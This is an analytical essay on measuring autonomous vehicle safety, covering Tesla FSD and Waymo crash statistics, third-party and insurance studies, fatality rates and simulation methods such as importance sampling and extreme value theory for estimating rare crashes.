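Even an outcome that looks objective, such as whether a car was towed, may need adjusting. When a human-driven car is towed after a crash, it's usually because the car can no longer drive. An ADS car may need towing after a much lighter impact that damaged only its sensors, and some companies may tow their cars as a matter of policy. Comparing tow-away crashes would then exaggerate the danger of the ADS.

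Five more recommendations concern transparency. Researchers should cite their data, summarise it, describe the fleet and where it operated, state the study's limitations, and document each step so that someone with the same data could repeat the analysis.

The remaining five concern interpretation. A study should address a specific question and draw conclusions only about that question, so a study of injury crashes cannot support a claim about deaths. This weighs against Hars's argument that a car with few minor crashes will probably have few fatal ones. Minor and severe crashes share some causes, but a reduction in one does not imply the same reduction in the other. Results from tests with a human behind the wheel are also weak evidence about rider-only driving.

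The checklist breaks these recommendations into items marked "required" or "recommended", but even the required ones apply only where they are relevant and the data allow. A reader can easily check whether a study matched its units, but has to judge whether it chose its methods to minimise bias. Scanlon and colleagues (the Waymo team) warn that as miles accumulate, a company can divide its data in more ways and publish only the flattering results. They advise publishing the benchmarks before the results and fixing the reporting period before the analysis.

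The last of the fifteen recommendations is to present crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one ADS drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

### Tesla's miles between collisions

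Tesla publishes miles per collision for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which despite its name is a driver-assistance system, not an automated driving system. In 2026, Electrek found that Tesla's safety page claimed 5.3 million miles per major collision with FSD, compared with 660,000 for the average US driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the counts behind the FSD figure, 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, and also gives figures for Teslas that people drove themselves.

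| | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas using FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million | 0.19 |
| Hand-driven Teslas with Active Safety | 2.2 million | 0.45 |
| Hand-driven Teslas without Active Safety | 855,000 | 1.17 |
| Average US vehicle, by Tesla's estimate | 660,000 | 1.52 |

FSD has 88% fewer major collisions per mile than the average US vehicle and 58% fewer than Teslas driven by a person with Active Safety. The second comparison is much fairer because it removes most of the differences between Teslas and other cars. Those hand-driven Teslas already have about 80% of FSD's reduction in collisions per mile relative to the average vehicle. In miles per collision, however, the largest gap is between FSD and the hand-driven Teslas.

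The US average also uses a different definition of a crash. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object that Tesla counts airbag deployments in its own cars but tow-away crashes for everyone else. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. The senators note that Tesla could have used the separate airbag category in federal data. They also object that the average US car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many modern safety features. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery" and finds that none of its headline claims stand up to scrutiny.

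Tesla says it divides the miles driven by all US vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes, so it counts vehicles rather than crashes. Those sources do not separate highway from other driving the way Tesla's data do. Tesla therefore calculates how the collision rate of its manually driven cars differs between the two kinds of road and applies the same proportions to the US average. This assumes that the collision rates of an old pickup and a new Tesla differ by the same factor on a highway as on a city street. If older cars are relatively worse in one setting, Tesla's benchmark collision rate will be too low there and too high in the other.

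Driver supervision is a more fundamental problem, because the figures measure FSD and a human together. The driver chooses when to switch FSD on and can take over when something goes wrong. A low collision rate could mean that FSD drives well, that drivers correct its mistakes, or that they use it mainly where driving is easy, so we can't tell from the rate how often the car would crash without a driver.

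Tesla counts a collision if FSD was active at any point in the five seconds before it. Tesla says it does this to include cases in which the driver takes over or the system switches itself off just before impact. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. A crash in which the driver took control ten seconds before impact, in a situation that FSD created, would appear in the federal reports but not in Tesla's rate. The senators add that Tesla collects the data automatically from the cars, so a crash that destroys the car's communication equipment may not be counted.

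Tesla's newer figures rely more on comparisons with its own cars. *Article 39*, Tesla's online collection of evidence for European exemptions, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in hand-driven Teslas, depending on the class of road. EVwire (2026) reports that European drivers using FSD had no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres up to late July 2026, while hand-driven Teslas with Active Safety had 88 in 429.3 million. At the hand-driven rate, FSD would have had about 8.6 collisions over that distance. The rule of three puts the upper confidence bound for FSD at about a third of the hand-driven rate. By 24 August, according to EVwire, the European data covered 102 million kilometres on all roads, and the FSD collision rate was about a quarter of the hand-driven rate.

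Luck cannot explain differences of this size, because with 830 major collisions in North America, the sampling error is only about 7%. More miles of the same kind would reduce that error but would not separate the software's contribution from the driver's. For that, Tesla would need a substantial record of rider-only miles.

### Dangerous driving without a crash

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would miss dangerous behavior that doesn't cause a crash. The senators list Teslas passing a school bus with its stop arm extended, near misses with children, and cars that freeze in front of emergency vehicles. They also cite a news report that five Waymo cars blocked first responders during a shooting. NHTSA's crash reports omit such events unless they lead to a crash.

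Suppose a fleet illegally passes stopped school buses 200 times in a year, and that on average a child steps out too late for the car to stop in one of every 1,000 such cases. The fleet would have an 82% chance of finishing the year without hitting a child. Its crash rate per million miles would then be as low as that of a fleet that always stops. Parents would reasonably object to the first fleet long before the danger showed up in its crash rate.

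Crash rates can also miss harm the fleet causes. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi stopped in the road, but excludes those in which nothing touches the robotaxi, because police records don't list untouched vehicles. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide as they swerve around it, the crash may appear in the federal reports but not in Waymo's comparison. Neither includes harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late because a robotaxi blocked the road.

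NHTSA describes its reporting order as an early warning of defects, not as a basis for comparing companies. The senators want the order to require reports of traffic violations, unplanned stops and interference with emergency vehicles, along with each fleet's miles. Miles would be a poor measure of exposure for many of these events. A car can pass a school bus illegally only where one has stopped, so the relevant exposure is the number of stopped school buses the fleet encountered. A company that suspended its service during school hours could greatly reduce its school bus violations per mile even if its cars were no better at stopping for buses.

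## What have the miles driven so far shown?

Kalra and Paddock had 1.3 million miles from Google's test fleet to work with. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, the latest total available in late November 2026. That is about 209 times as many miles, driven without a test driver to prevent crashes. Most of this driving is recent. The fleet had driven 56.7 million miles by the end of January 2025, and Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million by the end of March 2026. The fleet added about 50 million in the next three months.

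### Injury crashes

Waymo's researchers have repeated their comparison with human drivers as the miles grew. At 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers have, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). That distance was too short to compare serious-injury crashes, because human drivers would have had only one or two.

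Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, extended the peer-reviewed comparison to 56.7 million miles. They took Waymo's crash data from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and its mileage from Waymo's website. Their human benchmark came from police records and state mileage data, matched by location, road type and vehicle type. They sorted the crashes into eleven types and counted those with any reported injury, those in which an airbag deployed, and those with a suspected serious injury or a death.

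Waymo's rate was significantly lower on all three measures. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types, but this is weak evidence for the rarest types. Based on the 2026 benchmark, human drivers would have had about three head-on crashes with an airbag deployment over that distance, so a fleet with twice their rate would usually not have shown a statistically significant difference.

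Waymo's figures at 271.3 million miles are as follows. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own count.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
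| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82%. Its main page does not give the number of crashes, but these figures imply 3 where human drivers would have had 58. The city figures suggest that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

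### How three crashes can be enough

For three observed serious crashes, the exact 95% Poisson interval for the true average runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time if the average were 0.62, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 8.77. Dividing by the 271.3 million miles driven gives between 0.002 and 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. Dividing the multiplier for three failures, 7.75, by the same mileage gives a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound of 0.029 per million miles.

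All of these values are far below the human benchmark of 0.21. If the fleet had serious crashes at the human rate, the probability of seeing three or fewer would be less than one in a billion billion. Chance could plausibly explain the gap only if the benchmark were at least about seven and a half times too high.

We know much less about the size of the advantage. A reduction of 85% to 99% means that human drivers have serious crashes anywhere from 7 to 94 times as often as Waymo.

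The count also depends on who classifies the injuries. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks the crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Even if the true count were six instead of three, the reduction would be at least 77%, so no plausible error of this kind would change the conclusion.

The reduction in serious crashes has risen with each release, from 92% at Waymo's 170-million-mile update to 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271.3 million. The rise may not reflect safer driving, because all three percentages are consistent with the same three crashes spread over more miles, with no new serious crash in the last 100 million. If the underlying rate had not changed, a stretch that long without a serious crash would occur about 17% of the time. The reduction in injury crashes, which is based on far more data, stayed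 at 82% throughout.

About half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, 88 of 183, are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth of the crashes expected of human drivers. In most of them the other driver seems to have run into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) is based on a reporter's reading of the federal reports on 78 driverless Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, from August 2025 to March 2026. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a traffic light. When Waymo's cars did contribute to a crash, it was nearly always by being too cautious, such as by stopping in a bad place.

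### The Insurance Institute's count

Researchers outside the company have checked its safety record using their own method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024. After merging duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because the automated driving system was not driving, the car was not on a public road, or the event did not amount to a crash.

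They then read the remaining 736 descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they did not. They counted every "maybe" as a yes to avoid favouring the automated cars. This left 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos. This approach has the advantage of needing no correction for crashes that human drivers fail to report.

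The 64 crashes over about 50 million miles amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. For injury crashes the reduction is 81%, but seven of Waymo's crashes had an unknown outcome. If all seven had caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72%.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the federal reports. They found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had coded as "no", 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the "yeses". These percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted, which doesn't support their conclusion that the method was conservative. If the same shares applied to driverless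 Waymos, the count would be about 83 instead of 64, and the reduction 59% instead of 68%. Police may also be quicker to take an interest in a robotaxi than in an ordinary car, so the true reduction could lie between the two.

The results varied a great deal by city:

| Urban area | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
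| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

In Austin, Waymo had two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The exact confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate there could have been an eighth of the human rate or almost four times as high. The study's Austin data therefore don't support a conclusion either way. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

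The San Francisco result seems to clash with Waymo's figure of 90% fewer injury crashes in the same city. The two figures use different measures, but much of the gap comes from the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers in the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not yet operate. Waymo researchers weighted each part of the city by the fleet's miles and got a benchmark of 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, more than three times the Institute's 2.40. Against that benchmark, the 25 crashes the Institute counted would be an 81% reduction. Teoh and colleagues also warn that the official mileage for San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of a data error.

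The study's judgments are independent, but Waymo supplied both the miles and the crash descriptions. Some of its detailed results are also weaker than they look. According to the abstract, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven cars, but the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. The evidence is stronger that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead less often. The estimate is 91% less often, and the interval clearly excludes an equal rate.

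### Insurance claims

Two studies have compared Waymo with human drivers using liability claims instead of crash reports. Swiss Re and Waymo published the first in September 2023, based on 3.8 million miles. Insurance Journal (2023) reported 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily-injury claims, a 100% reduction. By the rule of three, zero claims in 3.8 million miles is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.8 claims per million miles, so the 100% figure is weak evidence about the true rate.

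Their second study, from December 2024, found 88% fewer property-damage claims over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars also had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven cars and, according to Waymo (2024), 90% fewer than newer ones. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles (Electrek, 2024), so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's much smaller sample. Its cars had nine property-damage claims where human drivers would have had about 75, and the exact 95% confidence interval for a count of nine gives a reduction of between 77% and 95%.

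These results agree well with the crash rates, although they come from different records and count different things. They are also old, and the 25.3 million miles they cover are less than a tenth of what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Counting fatal crashes is easier. Teoh and colleagues found none involving any company's automated cars in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, but it had a test driver aboard. For 2025 and 2026 the count comes from news reports, and Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) and Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) agree on three fatal crashes involving driverless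 Waymos:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in standstill traffic, in a collision involving at least five other vehicles. One person and a domestic animal died.
- **Arizona, 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing down to turn into a parking lot. The impact threw him into the road, and he died.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** A human driver hit a man who was crossing the street, and the impact threw him into the side of an empty Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) places the Waymo in the opposite lane.

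Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of them. There may be a fourth, because a speeding car hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, and The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026) lists the speeding car's driver as being in critical condition.

The crashes and miles used to calculate a rate must cover the same period and places. The 271.3 million miles run to June 2026 and exclude Dallas, so only the crashes in San Francisco and Arizona count. Those two fatal crashes give a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. With the multiplier for two failures, 6.30, the 95% upper confidence bound is 2.3 per 100 million miles.

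The human benchmark must also count vehicles involved in fatal crashes, whoever was to blame. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, partly because a single death can involve several vehicles. Waymo's upper bound is just above the human rate, so its record doesn't quite show, at 95% confidence, that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. A fleet with the human rate would average six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage and would have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

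With two fatal crashes, Waymo would have needed about 286 million miles to pass this test, and it had driven 271 million. It would need 352 million miles with three fatal crashes and 415 million with four. Waymo adds around 50 million miles a quarter, so one more fatal crash raises the required distance by more than a quarter's driving. The benchmark is also rough, because Teoh and colleagues did not match it to the districts where Waymo drives most.

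One could argue for counting only deaths caused by the robotaxi. Waymo would then have none, and the upper bound on its rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is half the human figure, so the comparison would favour Waymo only if human drivers were to blame in at least half of their fatal crashes. This is plausible, but none of these studies provides an at-fault benchmark for human drivers.

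The small numbers also make it risky to infer a death rate from the record on serious injuries. About a tenth of the serious crashes expected of human drivers would be fatal, but probably two of Waymo's three serious crashes were. The best estimate is that Waymo reduces serious crashes by 95% and fatal ones by 67%. With so few events, the difference could be chance, or it could mean that Waymo prevents a smaller share of the crashes in which a human driver hits its car at high speed.

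### Other companies, freeways, snow and new software

No other robotaxi company has published enough mileage for a comparison of this kind. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the early driverless miles that Waymo and its rival Cruise reported to the state from San Francisco. It found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers and Cruise significantly more often, based on only about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The Los Angeles Times reports that Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had 18 crashes in California in 2026, but doesn't give its mileage.

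The record also leaves out freeways, since Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets. Its cars had begun carrying passengers on freeways in several cities, but in November 2026 California barred them from the state's freeways. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА, reports that three Waymos had driven into an active construction zone, and a day later another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) lists eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision, so a crash count would have missed them.

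The cities in the record get hardly any snow, so neither Waymo's crash rate nor the human benchmark reflects winter driving. The published miles therefore cannot show how Waymo's cars will perform in winter in Denver, where the company planned to open its service before the end of 2026. Insurers face the same difficulty when they set premiums. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses how much weight to give an old claims record once operating conditions change.

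Waymo also pools the crashes of all its software versions, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes for each version. Most of the miles come from recent versions, since the fleet drove almost four-fifths of them after January 2025. But the pooled rate is an average over many releases, so a bad release may not show up in it. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. That drop could easily be due to chance, since there were 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024.

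Crude counts are also a poor guide to the trend. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo went from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. But some of that drop comes from a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports, so companies no longer have to report many of the most trivial contacts.

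## Can rare crashes be estimated without waiting for them?

Even Waymo's 271 million rider-only miles are not quite enough for a firm conclusion about fatal crashes. Developers with a new car have far less data, so they also test in simulation.

Simulation alone does not make crashes less rare. In plain Monte Carlo simulation, the computer generates traffic situations at the same frequency as they occur on the road, and the tester counts the crashes. To estimate the crash probability to within 20% at 95% confidence, the tester needs about 96 crashes, just as Kalra and Paddock needed 96 deaths. If one simulated trip in a million ends in a crash, that requires about 96 million trips. Realistic simulation is also slow. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) report in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* that their best traffic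 model needs about ten hours to simulate one hour at a single junction. At that speed, 96 million ten-second trips would take about 300 years if run one after another.

Importance sampling, multilevel splitting and extreme value theory can all produce an estimate from far fewer runs or miles.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous situations more common than they really are, then gives each crash a smaller weight to correct for this. The weight is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the situation in real traffic divided by its probability in the test:

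estimated crash probability = (1/n) × [c₁ × P(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + cₙ × P(xₙ)/q(xₙ)]

Here x₁ is the situation in the first run, and c₁ is 1 if that run ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. P is the probability in real traffic, and q is the probability in the test.

Suppose a car crashes exactly when the vehicle ahead brakes hard and another vehicle cuts in at the same moment. Each event happens in one trip out of 1,000, independently of the other, so both happen in one trip out of a million. A tester simulates trips in which each event happens half the time, so a quarter of the trips end in a crash. She weights each crash by its real probability divided by its simulated probability, which is (0.001 × 0.001)/(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.000004. In 288 trips she would see about 72 crashes, for an estimated crash rate of 72 × 0.000004/288, or one in a million. This estimate is as precise as one from 96 million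 trips simulated at the real frequencies.

Now suppose the car also crashes in nine trips out of a million because low sun blinds its camera. The true crash probability is then ten in a million. The tester doesn't know about the sun, so she leaves it at its natural frequency, and her 288 trips have a 99.7% chance of containing no such crash. She would report one crash in a million trips, give or take 20%, which is a tenth of the true rate.

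The method is still right on average. About once in 1,500 repetitions of the whole test, the sun would cause a crash in a trip with no braking or cut-in. That crash would have a weight of about 4, and the estimate would jump to nearly 14,000 in a million. A tester who runs the test only once will almost certainly get the low estimate.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that importance sampling can underestimate a rare event's probability even in a very simple case. The event occurs at both ends of a bell curve, but the sampler concentrates on one end. The estimate settles near the probability of that end alone, and the usual error check gives a small error.

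One method is to train a neural network to separate dangerous situations from harmless ones, and to draw the dangerous region too large on purpose. The resulting estimate is an upper bound on the true probability, so it may be too high. The bound holds only if any situation more extreme than a dangerous one is also dangerous. That is plausible for how hard the vehicle ahead brakes, but less so for the height of the sun, which may blind a camera at one angle and not at a lower one.

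### Training traffic to cause crashes

Choosing q by hand is easy when only two events matter. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) was an early application to a single manoeuvre, a car changing lanes in front of the automated vehicle. On a busy road, every nearby vehicle can brake, accelerate or change lanes at any moment, so there are too many combinations to adjust by hand.

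*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) uses a neural network to choose q. The surrounding vehicles mostly behave as human drivers do in recorded traffic. The network chooses moments when one of them may perform a dangerous manoeuvre, and sets the probability that it does. Since the simulator has both the natural and the altered probability of each manoeuvre, it can calculate the weight of a whole trip by multiplying the ratios of natural to altered probability.

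The network learns by trial and reward (reinforcement learning), but crashes are so rare that most of the training data contain nothing useful. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the time steps when no crash was possible, which made up 99.3% of the steps in one training task. A network trained on all the steps made no progress, while one trained on only the remaining steps learned to cause crashes.

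They also got confident underestimates of the crash rate when they trained the network on traffic it had generated itself, even though crashes became more frequent in training. Collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy solved the problem in all of their experiments.

In the basic experiment, a simulated automated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million trips in natural traffic and once in 310 trips in the altered traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed. To reach a margin of error of 30%, plain simulation needed 190 million trips and the new method about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. This reduction was much smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because crashes with very unequal weights are less informative than the same number of natural ones. It took about 290 weighted crashes to match the precision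 of 30 natural crashes. Over trips of 25 kilometres, the reduction was about 940-fold.

The team then drove a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual traffic on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The estimates reached the 30% margin after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while plain testing would have needed more than 20 million on each. The claim that the method can be 100,000 times faster is based on these figures.

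The evidence is much stronger for the simulated highway than for the tracks. On the highway, Feng and colleagues checked their estimate against 234 million plain simulated trips. On the tracks, the figures for plain testing are calculated, because nobody could drive 20 million tests there. Both comparisons use simulated natural traffic, not real roads. The simulation covers two of the six layers that researchers use to describe a driving scenario, the road's shape and the moving vehicles. It leaves out weather and temporary changes such as the closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars entered.

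### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling requires the tester to know or learn which conditions make a crash likely, while multilevel splitting requires only a measure of how close each run came to a crash. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speed and direction. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces multilevel splitting to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, who were studying how particles pass through matter.

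The tester sets a series of falling thresholds, L₁, L₂ and so on, down to contact. If T is the shortest time to collision in a run, the crash probability is a product:

P(crash) = P(T < L₁) × P(T < L₂, given T < L₁) × … × P(contact, given T < the last threshold)

If one run in ten gets from each level to the next, six levels give a probability of one in a million. The tester simulates a batch of trips, discards the nine-tenths that stayed above the first threshold, and copies the rest until the batch is full again. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) re-simulates each copy from an intermediate point, so every run in the new batch starts from a situation that is already somewhat dangerous. The tester repeats this for each remaining threshold. About 5,200 runs per level, or 31,000 in all, would give the same 20% precision as 96 million plain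 runs, if the copies behave independently once they restart.

In practice, the copies that splitting makes of one run tend to stay alike. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied splitting to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on a simulated highway with five other vehicles. They varied the weather and the other drivers' behaviour, and counted a failure when the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. OpenPilot failed in about one in 10,000 ten-second runs, or one failure per 1,250 miles.

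For an event that rare, ideal splitting, with one run in ten passing each level, would be about 70 times as efficient as plain simulation. Norden and colleagues measured a gain of up to 10 times. The gain rose to about 100 times when they used the failures they found to train an importance sampler. Plain simulation was better than splitting for events more common than about one in 1,000.

Because the tester doesn't choose the dangers in advance, splitting can find failures she did not expect. OpenPilot's failures clustered around direct sunlight and heavy rain. In one crash, the vision software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planning software used that information poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either part alone would have missed this. Splitting can still overlook a kind of failure if none of the early runs come near it, since later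 batches are built from the early runs that were kept.

### Near misses and extreme value theory

Near misses also happen on real roads, so a tester can use them without simulating any traffic. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a set of data. According to the theory, once a threshold is strict enough, the values beyond it follow a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. The tester fits this curve to the conflicts whose time to collision fell below a threshold of u seconds and extends it to zero, where the vehicles touch:

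P(contact, given a conflict) = (1 + ξ × u/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far conflicts typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ how quickly the tail thins out. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a scale of 0.3 and a shape of −0.1, the formula gives 0.5 to the power of 10, or about one contact in 1,000 conflicts. A fleet with one such conflict every 1,000 miles would crash about once every million miles.

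Small changes in the curve's shape parameter have large effects on the estimated chance of contact. At a shape of 0, one conflict in 150 would end in contact. At −0.2, the curve ends exactly at zero seconds, so no conflict would end in contact.

Even if the curve is exactly right, the tester has to estimate its shape from the data. In a million miles, this fleet would have 1,000 conflicts and, on average, one crash. If it had exactly one, the crash count alone would be consistent with anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 crashes per million miles. The fitted curve would narrow this to roughly 0.3 to 3.4. Estimating the crash rate to within 20% would take about 38 million miles with the curve, compared with 96 million by counting crashes. In this example, near misses are most useful for a rough early estimate.

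Liu and colleagues checked such extrapolations against police records from five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They used simulated conflicts between human drivers because planners want to judge a junction before it is built. One traffic model used a standard set of driving rules with default settings, and the other was trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic from 19 countries. The team ran each model five times for the morning peak hour at each junction, then fitted the curve to the simulated conflicts.

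The learned model's predicted number of crashes per year fell within the 95% confidence interval of the police figure at all five junctions when each hour was fitted separately and the results were averaged, and at three when the five hours were pooled before fitting. The rule-based model gave zero or invalid predictions at every junction, although earlier studies had used it successfully after calibrating it to local traffic.

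This agreement is encouraging because the method never used the crash records, but the test is weak. The five junctions had only 17 recorded crashes in three years, so the intervals are wide enough that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five. The same simulated traffic at one junction gave a prediction of 1.79 crashes a year with separate fits and 0.01 with pooled data. The calculation also treats every hour of the year like the morning peak.

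At one junction, the learned model directly produced 27 crashes in five simulated hours, or 47,304 a year, when the real figure was 2.67. At other junctions it produced none. The model had seen many near misses in its training data but hardly any crashes, so it simulated near misses realistically but not crashes. This matters for importance sampling and splitting because they usually count simulated crashes, and they can't give the right answer if those crashes are unrealistic.

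Near misses recorded by real cars avoid this problem. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues fitted extreme value models to conflicts in automated vehicles' perception data from San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads. In 2026 they extended the method to near misses with roadside infrastructure.

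### Scenario-based testing

Developers often test a car in simulation, on a closed track or on the road, using a list of difficult situations such as another car suddenly cutting in. Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that this scenario-based testing lacks a statistical foundation. Covering every item on the list does not tell a developer when to stop testing or how much risk remains.

They propose measuring the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario. To get it from a list, the tester multiplies the failure probability in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs on the road, and adds the results:

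failure probability = θ₁ × f₁ + θ₂ × f₂ + …

If a car fails in one out of 1,000 hard cut-ins, and hard cut-ins make up one in 1,000 situations, they contribute one failure per million situations. Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate, θ, for each type of situation. The frequency of each type, f, has to come from road data, and it changes as roads and traffic change.

Zhao and colleagues also show that scenario-based testing isn't always better at finding faults than ordinary driving. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests on each of 100 types of scenario, and the car has a fault that causes a failure in 1% of the cases of one type. The 100 tests of that type have a 63% chance of exposing the fault. If that type makes up only one in 10,000 situations on the road, testing 10,000 random situations would have about a 1% chance of exposing it. But if the type makes up half of all driving,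 the random tests would almost certainly find the fault. The fault would also matter far more in that case, because it would cause a failure in one situation out of 200 instead of one in a million.

### Checking the simulator against the road

Zhao and colleagues suggest a statistical test for whether a simulator is accurate enough. The tester estimates the failure probability on the road and in simulation, and accepts the simulator if the two estimates agree within a chosen tolerance at a chosen confidence.

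In the paper's invented example, a failure is a near miss. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The confidence that the two rates agree to within two percentage points is 83%, below the required 95%. The developer improves the simulator and gets 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%), which meets the 95% requirement. A run of 50,000 simulated scenarios then gives a rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

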